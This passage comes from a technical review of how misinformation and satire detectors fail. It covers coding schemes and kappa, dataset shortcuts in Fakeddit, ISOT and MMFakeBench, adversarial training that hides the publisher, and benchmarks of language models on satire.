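1. **Draw the sample.** A random sample of mistakes is needed to estimate shares. A selection of especially hard posts can turn up problems faster, but its percentages mean little. The sample should leave out posts that the developers examined while building the detector, and it should include correct verdicts if the aim is to calculate error rates.
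2. **Write a codebook.** This document defines each category and gives borderline examples. The categories can come from the mistakes themselves. For *BEAR-Bench* (2026), a test of business and academic reasoning, four readers wrote free comments on 150 wrong answers. A language model grouped the comments, and the team revised the groups into five categories. Definitions should be concrete: Wu and colleagues recommend "longer than 20 tokens" (roughly, words) over "long". In the same spirit, "the publisher describes itself as satirical" is easier to apply than "subtle wording".
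3. **Have two people code independently.** They should see the mistakes in random order and, if the sample covers several detectors, without knowing which one made which mistake.
4. **Measure their agreement.** If it is low, the codebook needs clearer definitions, and the readers should try the new version on fresh mistakes.
5. **Allow several causes per mistake.** Forcing a choice hides overlaps like the one in the flood post. The earliest-mistake rule is a reasonable alternative for a program that works in steps, but a fusion model has no such visible sequence.
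6. **Report misses and false alarms separately**, with counts as well as percentages.

The usual measure for the fourth step is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two readers would reach by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the readers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, but as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two readers decide for each of 50 missed fakes whether the wording was responsible:

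| | Reader B: yes | Reader B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: yes | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Reader A: no | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 22 | 28 | 50 |

They agree on 16 + 24 = 40 of the 50 posts, so *p*ₒ is 0.80. By chance, both would say "yes" with probability 20/50 × 22/50 = 0.176 and both "no" with probability 30/50 × 28/50 = 0.336, so *p*ₑ is 0.512. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512), or about 0.59.

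The correction matters most for rare categories. Suppose the same readers look for missing background knowledge. Both find it in 2 posts, each finds it in 5 posts where the other does not, and both rule it out in the remaining 38. They again agree on 40 of 50 posts, but kappa is only 0.17, because two people who nearly always say "no" will agree most of the time by chance. A review that reported only "80% agreement" would make the two categories look equally reliable.

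Agreement by chance becomes less likely when there are more categories of similar size. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026), a study of how vision-language models reason, had two language models label 3,000 written chains of reasoning. The models agreed on 89.5% of them, with a kappa of 0.86. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 25%, which is what four equally common labels would produce.

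The formula assumes one label per item. If readers may give several, they can calculate a separate kappa for each cause, as in the two examples above. Where their annotators could choose more than one label, Borenstein and colleagues use the share of posts on which the annotators have at least one label in common, and the Jaccard score. The Jaccard score is the number of labels that both annotators gave divided by the number that at least one gave. If one reader marks the flood post as both a contradiction and missing knowledge, and the other marks only missing knowledge, the score is 1/2.

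### Which steps the reviews took

| Review | Mistakes examined | Selection | Causes per mistake | Misses and false alarms | Test of causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkova and colleagues | Verdicts of five models, with examples | By agreement and confidence | None coded | Separate figures for each class | None |
| Li and colleagues | 1 | Own choice | One | One miss | None |
| He and colleagues | 100 | Random, half of each kind | One | Mixed together | None |
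| Shopnil and colleagues | 249 | All in a test of 1,000 posts | Not stated | Breakdown for false alarms only | Switched off parts of the detector |
| Lai | 85 | Convenience sample | One or both of two | False alarms only | Changed the prompt, rewrote articles |
| Chen and colleagues | 200 failed pairs | 50 from each kind of check | One, the earliest | Mixed together | Supplied missing facts |

Coding is the weakest point of these reviews. Lai worked alone, and neither He and colleagues nor Shopnil and colleagues report a codebook or a second reader. The kappa of 0.86 in Lai's paper measures how well two people agreed on whether an article was gossip, hard news, opinion or promotion, not on the reasons for the false alarms.

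### From an apparent reason to a tested cause

Even perfect agreement between readers would not show that they had found the cause of a mistake, since careful readers can share the same wrong guess. Van Miltenburg and colleagues warn that the output alone doesn't reliably show how a mistake came about. The model's own explanation is weak evidence too. *Seeing Is Not Checking* notes, citing earlier work, that such an explanation can differ from the computation that produced the answer.

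A reviewer can test an explanation by changing only the suspected factor, as Wu and colleagues did with the misleading names, and running the detector again. For the flood post, a reviewer who blames missing knowledge could add a sentence with the date of the photograph. If the verdict switches to "fake", the explanation gains support. The reviewer should also rerun the unchanged post, since some verdicts change between runs, and test a version with an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

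Changing only one factor is difficult in practice. To test whether gossip articles seem fake because of their style, Lai had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite 50 genuine ones as sober hard news. DeepSeek wrongly flagged 5 articles both before and after the rewrite, though three of the errors were corrected and three were new, while GPT-5.2's false alarms rose from 11 to 16. This counts against style as the main cause. But the rewrite also shortened the articles by 40% and kept only about half of the names. Losing those details could have made true stories less believable and cancelled out any benefit from the plainer style.

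Shopnil and colleagues switched off parts of their detector one at a time, which allows a rough check of their explanation for the false alarms. If a weak match between picture and text caused 61.2% of them, switching off the part that judges the match should have removed many, but false alarms rose from 103 to 114. Switching off the web search reduced them to 71, which suggests that the search caused more false alarms than the review implies.

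This test is also confounded. The final prompt accepts a post only if all three checks give favourable results, so a missing answer may itself push the verdict towards "fake". With all three checks switched off, the detector flagged 292 of the 300 genuine posts as fake. A better test would leave the matching part in place, set its answer to "matches" for the 63 posts in question, and count how many verdicts change.

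Chen and colleagues got closer to that by giving their program the facts it needed. In their manual review of pairs that require specialist knowledge, they had attributed 56% of the failures to not finding a source or not matching it to the right object. When they supplied the evidence, the share of solved pairs rose from 15% to 60%, which cut the number of failures by about 53%. The two figures may not cover exactly the same pairs, but the review and the experiment point to the same cause.

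*Seeing Is Not Checking* found little support for another plausible explanation. It inserted false statements into the reasoning of vision-language models and tested whether the models adopted them because they were no longer attending to the picture. Measured attention to the picture was almost as high when the models adopted a false statement as when they recovered from it.

Reviews rarely publish such negative results, although doing so would save other researchers from repeating the same guess. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of how language models explain their own behaviour, includes them in its report format. The report lists each supported cause with the input change that tested it and the effect on the error rate, then lists the causes that the tests ruled out.

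## Error rates by type of deception in labelled datasets

Researchers can label every item in a dataset by type of deception before any detector runs, then count the errors within each type. Unlike an error review, which sorts a detector's mistakes afterwards, this method supplies the error rates missing from He and colleagues' table, and nobody has to guess why a post fooled the detector. Its weak point is the labels, because someone has to assign a type to thousands or even millions of posts, and the easiest way is to go by where each post came from.

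### Reddit posts labelled by forum

Nakamura and colleagues labelled the posts in Fakeddit, their Reddit dataset, according to which of 22 forums each post came from. For quality control, they relied on the forums' moderators, dropped posts that users had voted down, and read ten posts from each forum, discarding the forum if any of the ten did not fit.

The best detector, a fusion model that combined text and images to choose among six labels, classified 85.9% of the test posts correctly, compared with 76.8% for the best text-only model and 75.5% for the best image-only model.

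| Label | Source of the posts | Share misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Imposter content | Two forums of text-generating bots | 55.7% |
| Satire | Four forums, including one for The Onion | 32.8% |
| True | Eight forums, mostly for news and photographs | 17.9% |
| False connection | Four forums, including one for objects that look like faces | 17.8% |
| Misleading content | Three forums, including one for propaganda posters | 16.9% |
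| Manipulated content | Comments in one Photoshop contest forum | 3.3% |

These figures count any wrong label among the six as an error. Labelling a satirical post "misleading content" was an error, even though the model had recognised the post as fake, so the 32.8% for satire is not the share of satirical posts mistaken for true ones. Nakamura and colleagues say that the model often mislabelled posts as "true", but they don't give the share of errors. For true posts, every wrong label is a false alarm, so the model flagged 17.9% of genuine posts as some kind of fake.

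Many posts labelled as fake are not what most people would call fake news. For example, a historical propaganda poster counts as misleading content even if its caption describes it accurately. Two of the researchers labelled 150 posts by hand to check the categories, and their kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was only 0.54. If chance agreement was between 17% and 30%, they chose the same label for about 62% to 68% of the posts.

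The model matched the forum's label 86% of the time, far more often than two people agreed with each other. It had probably learned what posts from each forum look like.

### Why doctored pictures look easy in Fakeddit

Manipulated content is by far the easiest type to classify in Fakeddit, with an error rate of 3.3%, whereas He and colleagues attributed 25 of their 100 mistakes to convincing manipulation. Both figures can be true, since one is an error rate and the other a share of errors, but the Fakeddit figure probably also understates how hard doctored pictures are to detect.

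All of Fakeddit's manipulated posts are comments from the forum photoshopbattles, where one user posts a photograph and others compete to edit it. The contestants have no reason to hide their edits. Their posts also share a format, so a model could do well by recognising contest comments without detecting any editing. Nakamura and colleagues deleted giveaway words such as "PsBattle" from the text, but the style of the comments remained.

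The bot posts, which have the highest error rate, fit this explanation. The bots were trained to imitate many other forums, so their posts have less of a style of their own. The order of the table may reflect how recognisable each forum is as much as how hard each kind of deception is to detect.

For *MMFakeBench*, a later dataset, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) had ten volunteers review 7,693 of Fakeddit's manipulated posts and select 550 in which the edit changed the facts. They tested GPT-4V, a vision-language model from 2023, without training it on the dataset. It caught fewer than half of the edited pictures, while Fakeddit's own model had correctly classified almost 97% of manipulated posts. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ and the volunteers left out purely cosmetic edits, but the gap is what one would expect if much of the Fakeddit model's success came from recognising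 the forum.

A more direct test would be to leave one forum out of the training data and then test the model on it. For satire, a researcher could leave out the posts from Waterford Whispers News, an Irish satirical site. Manipulated content comes from only one forum, so this test is impossible for that category.

### What a score of 99% measured

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined the same problem in a popular text dataset, the ISOT corpus, also known as "Fake and Real News". Its 21,417 genuine articles all come from the news agency Reuters, and its 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Detectors routinely score above 98% on it. Verma found three obvious shortcuts:

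- The dataset lists a subject for each article, and genuine and fake articles never share one. A classifier that saw only the subject got every article right.
- The name Reuters appears in 99.2% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones.
- Without a check for duplicates, 19.4% of the test articles also appear word for word in the training set.

When Verma removed these, the F1-score of a simple classifier based on word frequencies fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. It was still 0.926 after Verma also deleted the 1,000 most informative words. Words such as "said" and the names of weekdays pointed to genuine articles, while "video" and "featured image" pointed to fake ones. These words reflect the habits of different newsrooms and websites, which are spread so widely through the text that deleting a list of giveaway words lowers the score only slightly.

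The large drops came when Verma changed the test articles. The next table shows results for the best word-frequency classifier and DistilBERT, a small language model, both trained without the three shortcuts. The percentages are calculated from the published recall and balanced accuracy.

| Test articles | Word frequencies: misses | Word frequencies: false alarms | DistilBERT: misses | DistilBERT: false alarms |
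|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the corpus | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Later dates | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Different subjects | 5.0% | 5.5% | 0.1% | 77% |
| A different dataset, LIAR | 30% | 62% | 36% | 54% |

DistilBERT was nearly perfect on the random sample, but it flagged about three quarters of the genuine articles on unfamiliar subjects as fake. The usual checks would have missed this problem. On held-out articles about familiar subjects, its F1-score was 0.9995. Testing on later articles also missed it, presumably because the publishers' style hardly changed over the period.

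LIAR consists of short political claims checked by the American site PolitiFact. On these claims, both detectors did worse than a program that always answers "real". The claims average 18 words and the ISOT articles about 415, and Verma acknowledges that this difference may explain part of the failure. The test on different subjects avoids this problem, but it doesn't isolate the effect of topic because the subjects may also differ in their sources.

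### A benchmark assembled by type

Liu and colleagues tried to avoid tying each type to a single source. MMFakeBench has 11,000 pairs of text and picture in four classes:

- **False text (30%).** The rumours come from fact-checking sites, altered Wikipedia sentences and ChatGPT. Each has a picture that seems to support it, either generated or taken from a news archive.
- **Doctored picture (10%).** The text is accurate, but the picture is one of the 550 from the Photoshop contests or one of 550 generated images, such as the Queen's face appearing in the Thames.
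- **Mismatch (30%).** Text and picture are each acceptable alone but don't belong together. Some pairs combine a caption with a photograph from another story, and others have a changed word or object.
- **Real (30%).** These pairs come from news sites, Reddit and a collection of captioned everyday photographs.

Using several sources for each type makes it harder for a detector to rely on shortcuts, but some shortcuts probably remain. Many of the false texts come with generated pictures, while the real texts come with photographs, so a detector could flag a false claim from the picture alone.

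In *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?*, Sharma and Patil (2026) trained 225 combinations of encoders and classifiers on MMFakeBench. They measured the AUROC of each, which is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine post, so guessing gives 50%. The average was 83%, and it fell only to about 77% without the text, even though the benchmark labels the picture as the false part in just one of every seven fakes.

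The labels also allow only one type per post. A rumour written by ChatGPT and paired with a generated picture counts as false text, so a model that answers "doctored picture" is marked wrong even though the picture is fake. Borenstein and colleagues mention the same limitation in their own categories, because a miscaptioned photograph can have both the wrong date and the wrong place.

Liu and colleagues asked 80 people to classify 50 posts each. The participants chose the right class 37.9% of the time. Their answers were right about whether a post was real or fake 56.8% of the time, while always answering "fake" would have scored 70%.

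### How vision-language models do on each type

The error rate for a type of deception can depend heavily on how researchers prompt the model. When Liu and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.6-34B, an open model, to choose among the four classes directly, its F1-score on doctored pictures was 0. Splitting the task into separate checks of the text, the picture and the match between them raised the score to 33%, and having the model reason about each check before deciding raised it to 62%. With the same procedure, GPT-4V scored lower than LLaVA on doctored pictures (57%) but much higher on false text (67% against 38%).

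For newer models, Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MM-VeriAgent*, report these accuracies on 1,000 MMFakeBench posts, using a single prompt and no tools:

| Model | Real or fake | Correct class of four |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.6% | 71.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 86.7% | 69.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.6% | 53.4% |

The difference between the columns is the share of posts that the model recognised as fake but put in the wrong class, about 9% of all posts for GPT-5.5 and 25% for GPT-5-mini. The model that looks best at naming the type of fake is not the best at telling real posts from fake ones.

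Li and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on each type of deception separately, using 300 fakes of that type and 300 genuine posts, so guessing would score 50%. They then gave it various tools, one at a time, and also tested specialised detectors. They give no breakdown by type for the two larger models.

| Type | GPT-5-mini alone | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| False text | 63% | 75%, with Google search |
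| Doctored picture | 66% | 94%, a specialised image detector |
| Mismatch | 53% | 92%, with a tool that describes the picture in words |

With 600 posts per test, the margin of error for GPT-5-mini is about 4 points. Its result on mismatches is therefore indistinguishable from guessing, and the order of the other two types could be due to chance.

The jump from 53% to 92% suggests that GPT-5-mini is much better at comparing two texts than at comparing a text with a picture. The gain will not be as large for every miscaptioned photograph. For example, a description of the flood picture would mention a flooded high street, which is what the false caption would lead a reader to expect.

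DFFreq, which scored 94% on doctored pictures, looks for AI-generated images, but half of the benchmark's doctored pictures are Photoshop edits. If the 300 fakes in the test had the same mix, a detector that caught only the generated ones could have scored at most 75%. DFFreq must then have flagged roughly three quarters of the Photoshop edits as well. Perhaps the edited pictures were compressed or resized in a way that leaves traces similar to those of AI generation, in which case the detector may have benefited from another shortcut. An older image detector, UnivFD, scored 31% on the same test, well below chance, so either it reacted to something more common in the genuine pictures or there was a problem with the scoring.

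AI-generated material is the hardest type in another labelled dataset. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* tested whether models with access to search could work out what was false in a video. GPT-5.5 got 61% of the individual points right overall, but only 11% to 17% where the manipulation was AI-generated. The results are compatible, because working out what has changed in a video is harder than deciding whether a picture is fake, but they show that a ranking of types from one benchmark may not hold in another.

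Small samples add to the uncertainty. *T^2Agent* (2025) presents a detector that plans its own searches and checks, and tests it on 1,000 MMFakeBench posts, only 100 of which have doctored pictures. An error rate based on 100 posts can easily be off by 10 points. The detector was also tested on AMG, which has a separate class for pictures from the wrong time. The flood post would belong in that class, which has 90 test posts. Across all AMG classes, the detector with GPT-4o was right 57.9% of the time, while always answering "real" would have scored 59.1%.

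### Using the rates on other posts

If error rates by type carried over to new material, one could estimate a detector's recall on any collection by multiplying its recall on each type by that type's share of the fakes and adding the results. For example, MMFakeBench has three text-image mismatches for every doctored picture, so a detector that catches 90% of doctored pictures and 40% of mismatches would catch about 53% of the two types combined.

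The mix of deception types is different on social media. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) classified about 66,000 picture posts that had received Community Notes, the corrections that X users attach to misleading posts. About 60% were miscaptioned, 23% edited and 16% AI-generated. The same detector would catch about 60% of posts in this mix.

The calculation holds only if the detector still catches 90% and 40% when the posts come from a different source. Sharma and Patil's experiments make that doubtful. They trained detectors on each of three datasets and tested them on all three. Besides MMFakeBench, they used MiRAGeNews, which contains AI-generated news, and VLDBench, a collection of articles with pictures. The table gives the average AUROC.

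| Trained on | Tested on MMFakeBench | Tested on MiRAGeNews | Tested on VLDBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMFakeBench | 83% | 68% | 57% |
| MiRAGeNews | 69% | 95% | 49% |
| VLDBench | 55% | 53% | 68% |

Every detector did worse on datasets it had not been trained on, and several performed close to chance. These were simple classifiers on top of fixed encoders, so more elaborate models might decline less. However, Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with HAMMER, a specialised detector of manipulated text-image pairs. It scored 83% on the dataset it was built for and 44% on MMFakeBench. Further training on 1,000 MMFakeBench examples raised its MMFakeBench score to 72% but lowered its score on the original dataset to 63%.

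Some of this loss may come from differences in the types of deception the datasets contain, rather than from shortcuts. For example, a detector trained on AI-generated news has had little chance to learn about miscaptioned photographs. Separating the two explanations requires a test that keeps the type of deception the same and changes only the source.

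## Experiments on satire

Researchers have come closer to running such a test for satire than for any other type. They have trained a classifier to rely less on the publisher's style, and they have tested classifiers on articles from publishers absent from the training data. Satire is also a common source of mistakes. Fakeddit's best model, for instance, misclassified 32.8% of satirical posts.

### Why satire is hard to classify

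Satirical news copies the form of a news report, with a dateline, a neutral tone and statements from officials. Often only one absurd detail shows that it is satire, and a reader has to know what is plausible to notice it. *Adversarial Training for Satire Detection* (McHardy, Adel and Klinger, 2019) gives an example from a German satirical site. In November 2016 the site reported that YouTube had settled its long dispute with Gema, the society that collects royalties for musicians in Germany. It added that Germans could now watch every music video again, as long as the videos had no sound. The settlement was real, and without the condition about sound the report could have appeared in a newspaper.

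Such a story is also false without being meant to deceive, so labelling it by its truth gives a different result from labelling it by its author's intent. Some readers still take satire literally. *A Multi-Modal Method for Satire Detection using Textual and Visual Cues* (Li, Levi and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey in which up to 28% of Republican respondents and 14% of Democratic ones thought that stories from the Babylon Bee, an American satirical site, were "definitely true". Public AI systems have also repeated satire as fact.

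Most experiments test only whether a detector can distinguish satire from regular news, which avoids the conflict between truth and intent. A miss is then a satirical text that the detector labels regular news, and a false alarm is regular news that it labels satire.

### Training a classifier to ignore the publisher

Researchers usually label satire by publisher, so everything from The Onion counts as satire and everything from The New York Times as regular news. McHardy and colleagues suspected that classifiers trained on such labels learn to recognise publishers. In one earlier dataset, the training and test sets used different satirical sites but the same regular news sites. A classifier could therefore learn to recognise the regular sites and label everything else satire.

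To test their suspicion, they collected about 330,000 German articles, including 9,643 satirical ones, from four regular and eleven satirical publishers. They then trained a classifier with an adversary, a second classifier that tries to name the publisher. The system has three parts:

1. The feature extractor reads up to 500 words of an article and turns them into a list of numbers.
2. The satire detector uses this list to estimate the probability that the article is satire.
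3. The publication identifier, which is the adversary, uses the same list to estimate which of the 15 publishers the article comes from.

Each of the two classifiers has a loss, which is the average of −log *P*, where *P* is the probability it gave to the correct answer. The loss is high when the classifier is often wrong. Let *J*ₛ be the loss for satire and *J*ₚ the loss for publishers, and let *s*, *p* and *f* stand for the adjustable numbers in the satire detector, the publication identifier and the feature extractor. Training repeats three updates:

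*s* ← *s* − *η* ∂*J*ₛ/∂*s*

*p* ← *p* − *η* ∂*J*ₚ/∂*p*

*f* ← *f* − *η* (∂*J*ₛ/∂*f* − *λ* ∂*J*ₚ/∂*f*)

The step size is *η*. The first two updates make each classifier better at its own task. The third changes the feature extractor to lower the satire loss and, because of the minus sign before *λ*, to raise the publisher loss. The extractor thus learns to produce lists that help detect satire but are of little use for identifying the publisher. A larger *λ* puts more weight on hiding the publisher, and with *λ* = 0 the extractor learns from the satire task alone.

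| Model | Satire precision | Satire recall | Satire F1 | Publisher named correctly | Publisher F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53.9% | 37.8% |
| No adversary | 99.0% | 50.1% | 66.5% | 55.7% | 49.3% |
| Adversary, *λ* = 0.2 | 99.4% | 49.4% | 66.0% | 54.8% | 39.5% |
| Adversary, *λ* = 0.7 | 85.0% | 42.5% | 56.6% | about 0% | about 0% |

With *λ* = 0.2, the identifier named the most common publisher, the Süddeutsche Zeitung, for 98.2% of articles, so it had almost no information left for telling publishers apart. The classifier caught only about seven fewer of the roughly 960 satirical articles in the test set than before.

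McHardy and colleagues conclude that the ordinary classifier had learned to recognise publishers, and that the adversary made it rely on the language of satire instead. They illustrate this with attention weights, which indicate how much each word contributes to the list of numbers. In an article from Der Postillon, a German satirical site, the ordinary classifier put its weight on "dpo", the site's parody of the news agency dpa. The adversarially trained classifier ignored "dpo" and gave weight to "series of murders". In another article, which joked that refugees could bring their families only if they brought their mothers-in-law too, the adversarially trained classifier concentrated its weight on the joke, while the ordinary classifier spread its weight evenly.

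This was a real experiment, since only the training changed, but the numbers support the conclusion less firmly than the examples do. The ordinary classifier's features clearly contained some information about publishers, because the identifier's F1-score was 11.5 points above that of always naming the same newspaper. But the classifier's decisions may not have depended on this information. If they had depended on it heavily, removing it should have lowered the score by more than half a point, unless the classifier found other cues that worked equally well. "Series of murders" is also a strange cue for satire, as the regular press reported on those murders at length.

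The adversary may also have failed to remove some of the publisher's style. McHardy and colleagues mention other researchers' warning against trusting this kind of training blindly, and a new identifier trained on the finished features might still recognize some publishers. The training cannot remove all information about the publisher, because each source in the corpus is either all satire or all regular news, so features that reveal satire also narrow down the publisher. This may be why satire detection got worse at *λ* = 0.7.

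The main reason to hide the publisher from a classifier is to make it work on publishers it has not seen. McHardy and colleagues did not test this, because they split their articles at random and all 15 publishers could appear in both the training and test sets. *SaRoCo* (Rogoz, Găman and Ionescu, 2021) tested it on Romanian news, with separate publishers for training and testing. The models classified less than 73% of the test articles correctly, while people got 87% right. Most of the articles evidently contained enough information to recognise the satire, but the models could not use it.

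### Traces of editing in satirical pictures

Satirical sites often splice pictures together, for example by putting the Hulk next to Donald Trump. Li and colleagues therefore expected a program that finds edited pictures to help detect satire. They collected headlines and pictures from 4,000 satirical and 6,000 regular articles and trained several models on them.

The editing detector used error level analysis, which saves a JPEG picture again at a known quality and measures how much each pixel changes. If a part that comes from another picture was compressed differently before, it changes by a different amount. A small neural network then classified the maps of these changes.

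The model classified only 44.2% of the pictures correctly, although labeling every article regular news would have been correct 60% of the time. Its accuracy and F1-score imply that it flagged about 75% of the satirical pictures and 76% of the regular ones, so it could not distinguish between them. An ordinary image classifier reached 73.5% accuracy, a text classifier using only headlines reached 91.3%, and a fusion model reached 93.8%.

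Li and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor result. Pictures on the web have usually been saved many times, which weakens the differences the method relies on. Reputable news organisations also edit their photographs, to adjust lighting or blur backgrounds, for instance, so traces of editing do not imply satire. There may also have been a training problem. The network's AUROC was 44.6%, further below 50% than chance would explain, so it tended to give regular pictures higher satire scores than satirical ones. Training on pictures from the same websites should have corrected such a consistent error.

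The ordinary image classifier did find something useful in the pictures, but it could have been the kinds of pictures each website tends to use. The same ten websites supplied all the articles, and nothing indicates that Li and colleagues kept any of those websites out of training. The 91.3% result for headlines has the same weakness.

Li and colleagues then read a random fifth of the fusion model's mistakes, or about 25 articles, and describe three apparent causes without counting them:

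- The model may have taken a figure of speech literally. It labelled the genuine headline "Tammy Duckworth bursts into VP contention" as satire.
- It lacked knowledge of current events. It accepted a Babylon Bee story in which the alt-right, a far-right movement, welcomed the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders as its newest member. The picture was no help, because it was the unaltered thumbnail of a real podcast episode.
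- The story was bizarre but true. A cardboard cutout of Jeffrey Epstein really did appear in the stands at a British football match.

The last case shows that a detector that recognized absurdity perfectly would still raise some false alarms. Whether the Epstein story is true depends on what happened at the match, but general knowledge of what is plausible would suggest that it is false.

### Telling satire from other false posts

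A platform that wants to remove fake news but leave satire alone needs a detector that can separate these two kinds of false text. Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury (2026), in *WISE*, trained ten small language models for this task on 20,000 post titles from Fakeddit, half of them satire. The best model, MiniLM, classified 87.58% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It mislabelled 13% of the satire and 12% of the fake news.

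The labels come from Fakeddit, so half of the "fake news" consisted of comments from the Photoshop contest and the other half of misleading content, including the propaganda posters. A model can separate much of this from Onion-style headlines without detecting the author's intent.

The smallest model, with only two layers and 4.4 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), still reached 82.4%, five points below a model almost thirty times its size. A network that small is unlikely to have stored much information about politics or public figures, so its score is further evidence that most of the task can probably be solved from wording alone.

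Chhetri and colleagues note that earlier studies scored between the mid-70s and low 80s on a collection of 486 fake and satirical articles, and they credit their own higher score to more data and a more rigorous method. The labels could explain the higher score equally well, because the earlier articles were all about politics and had individually verified labels, so a model could gain less from recognising the topic or the forum.

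They also found that small and large models misclassified many of the same titles. They attributed this to real ambiguity, but titles that users had posted in the wrong forum would produce the same pattern.

### Romanian sentences without names

Large general-purpose models can classify satire without training on labelled examples, which keeps them from learning a dataset's shortcuts. Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, tested several of them on single sentences from Romanian news, each labelled satirical or factual by human annotators. Tags such as "person" or "organisation" replaced the names so that a model could not associate certain politicians with satire.

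The main test set consists of artificial variants of about 2,070 of these sentences. In each variant, a program translated some words into English, German, French or Italian to imitate how bilingual people mix languages. The table gives the results for this set, with false alarms on the original Romanian sentences for comparison. "Zero-shot" means the model received instructions but no examples, and "fine-tuned" means it was trained further on labelled sentences from the same dataset. The balanced accuracies were calculated from the published error rates.

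| Model | False alarms, original Romanian | False alarms, mixed | Misses, mixed | Balanced accuracy, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, zero-shot | 76.3% | 92.0% | 1.2% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Luna, zero-shot | 46.6% | 48.5% | 10.1% | 71% |
| Gemma 4 31B, zero-shot | 37.5% | 40.6% | 19.1% | 70% |
| GPT-5 mini, zero-shot | 28.2% | 27.8% | 32.6% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 27B, fine-tuned | – | 26.1% | 21.5% | 76% |
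| Gemma 4 31B, fine-tuned | – | 22.2% | 21.7% | 78% |

Gemma 3 27B labeled 92% of the factual mixed-language sentences as satire, which makes it useless as a detector even though it missed almost no satire. The rate was already 76% on plain Romanian, so mixing the languages worsened the problem but did not cause it. Another breakdown in the paper gives Gemma 4 31B a zero-shot false alarm rate of about 49% on the mixed sentences, but the 40.6% in the table fits the model's reported accuracy better.

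GPT-6 Luna and GPT-5 mini have nearly the same balanced accuracy, because GPT-5 mini raises far fewer false alarms but misses three times as much satire. The two models seem about equally able to tell satire from fact and differ mainly in how readily they answer "satire". The prompt may have encouraged that answer by addressing the model as an expert in detecting satire and irony.

Some of the sentences contain very little information for telling satire from fact. In one factual sentence, the speakers ask what choice they have apart from attacking passers-by in the street. One satirical example contains only a masked name and the word "contemplative". An article would normally supply the context, but the model receives neither the article nor the name.

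Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering did not always help. RoLlama 3.1 8B, a small Romanian model, produced more false positives when prompted this way. It treated the factual sentence "Prompt, as always!" as ironic and enthusiasm about a "revolutionary invention" as a sign of satire.

Fine-tuning raised the balanced accuracy of Gemma 4 31B from 70% to 78% and that of Gemma 3 27B from 53% to 76%. Part of this gain could come from learning how often to answer "satire". Another part could come from learning the publishers' style, because the dataset is split by sentence and not by publisher, so the same publisher can appear in both the training and test data. A test on publishers not seen in training, as in *SaRoCo*, would show how much of the gain remains.

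Smădu and colleagues also had people check a small sample of the mixed sentences and keep the 391 that sounded natural. On these, four larger and more capable models (GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol) had average F1-scores between 55% and 61%, no better than Gemma 4 31B at 62%. The 391 sentences come from only 50 originals, so small differences in score mean little.

### Recognising satire and knowing its target

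A model can correctly classify an article as satire and still fail to identify what it satirizes. Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026) tested this in *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, using 500 articles from The Onion and 500 from The Betoota Advocate, an Australian satirical site. Their prompt told the models that the articles were satire and asked them to name the target, meaning the real event, person or phenomenon behind the article, and explain how the satire worked. The models could search the web before answering.

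Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the answers from 1 to 5. For the target, a 1 means the answer named no real target or a wrong one, and a 5 means it was fully accurate. The table gives average scores for the main prompt, which asked for the narrator's surface account, the author's actual view and the gap between them.

| Model | Target, Betoota | Target, The Onion | Explanation, Betoota | Explanation, The Onion |
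|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.93 | 1.96 | 2.46 | 2.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.97 | 2.14 | 3.02 | 3.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.14 | 2.28 | 3.06 | 3.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.97 | 2.33 | 3.57 | 3.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.14 | not tested | 5.00 | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.54 | not tested | 5.00 | not tested |

Even with the information that an article was satire, the four small models often failed to identify its target. About half of their answers got the lowest target score, often because they treated the article's invented characters as real. One Betoota article mocked a girlfriend who stops scrolling on her phone to announce that she will read 20 books this year. One model described her as a real influencer with over 38,000 Instagram followers and a job in recruitment. Its answer scored 1 for the target and 5 for the explanation.

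The two GPT-5.6 models usually identified the target, although they were tested on only 100 Betoota articles. They mostly answered without searching, so they seem to have drawn the background from their training data or inferred it from the text.

The target scores are more reliable than the explanation scores. Three of the researchers rated 50 of Llama's answers and agreed well on the target but poorly on the explanation. They also scored more generously than Gemini, averaging 2.70 for the target against Gemini's 1.98. A good explanation score may partly reflect use of the requested format. When Gupta and colleagues kept the four-step structure but dropped the literary terms, explanation scores rose further in seven of eight comparisons, while target scores hardly changed.

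### Learned style or missing knowledge

If detectors mainly learn style, they should do well on familiar publishers and worse on new ones. The low scores in *SaRoCo* and the success of very small models in *WISE* both fit this. The experiment by McHardy and colleagues fits less well, because their classifier did almost as well when it could no longer easily identify the publisher. It may have found real signs of humour, or a tone that many satirical sites share. A shared tone would carry over to new publishers better than a word like "dpo", but a detector that relied on it would still fail on satire written in a different tone.

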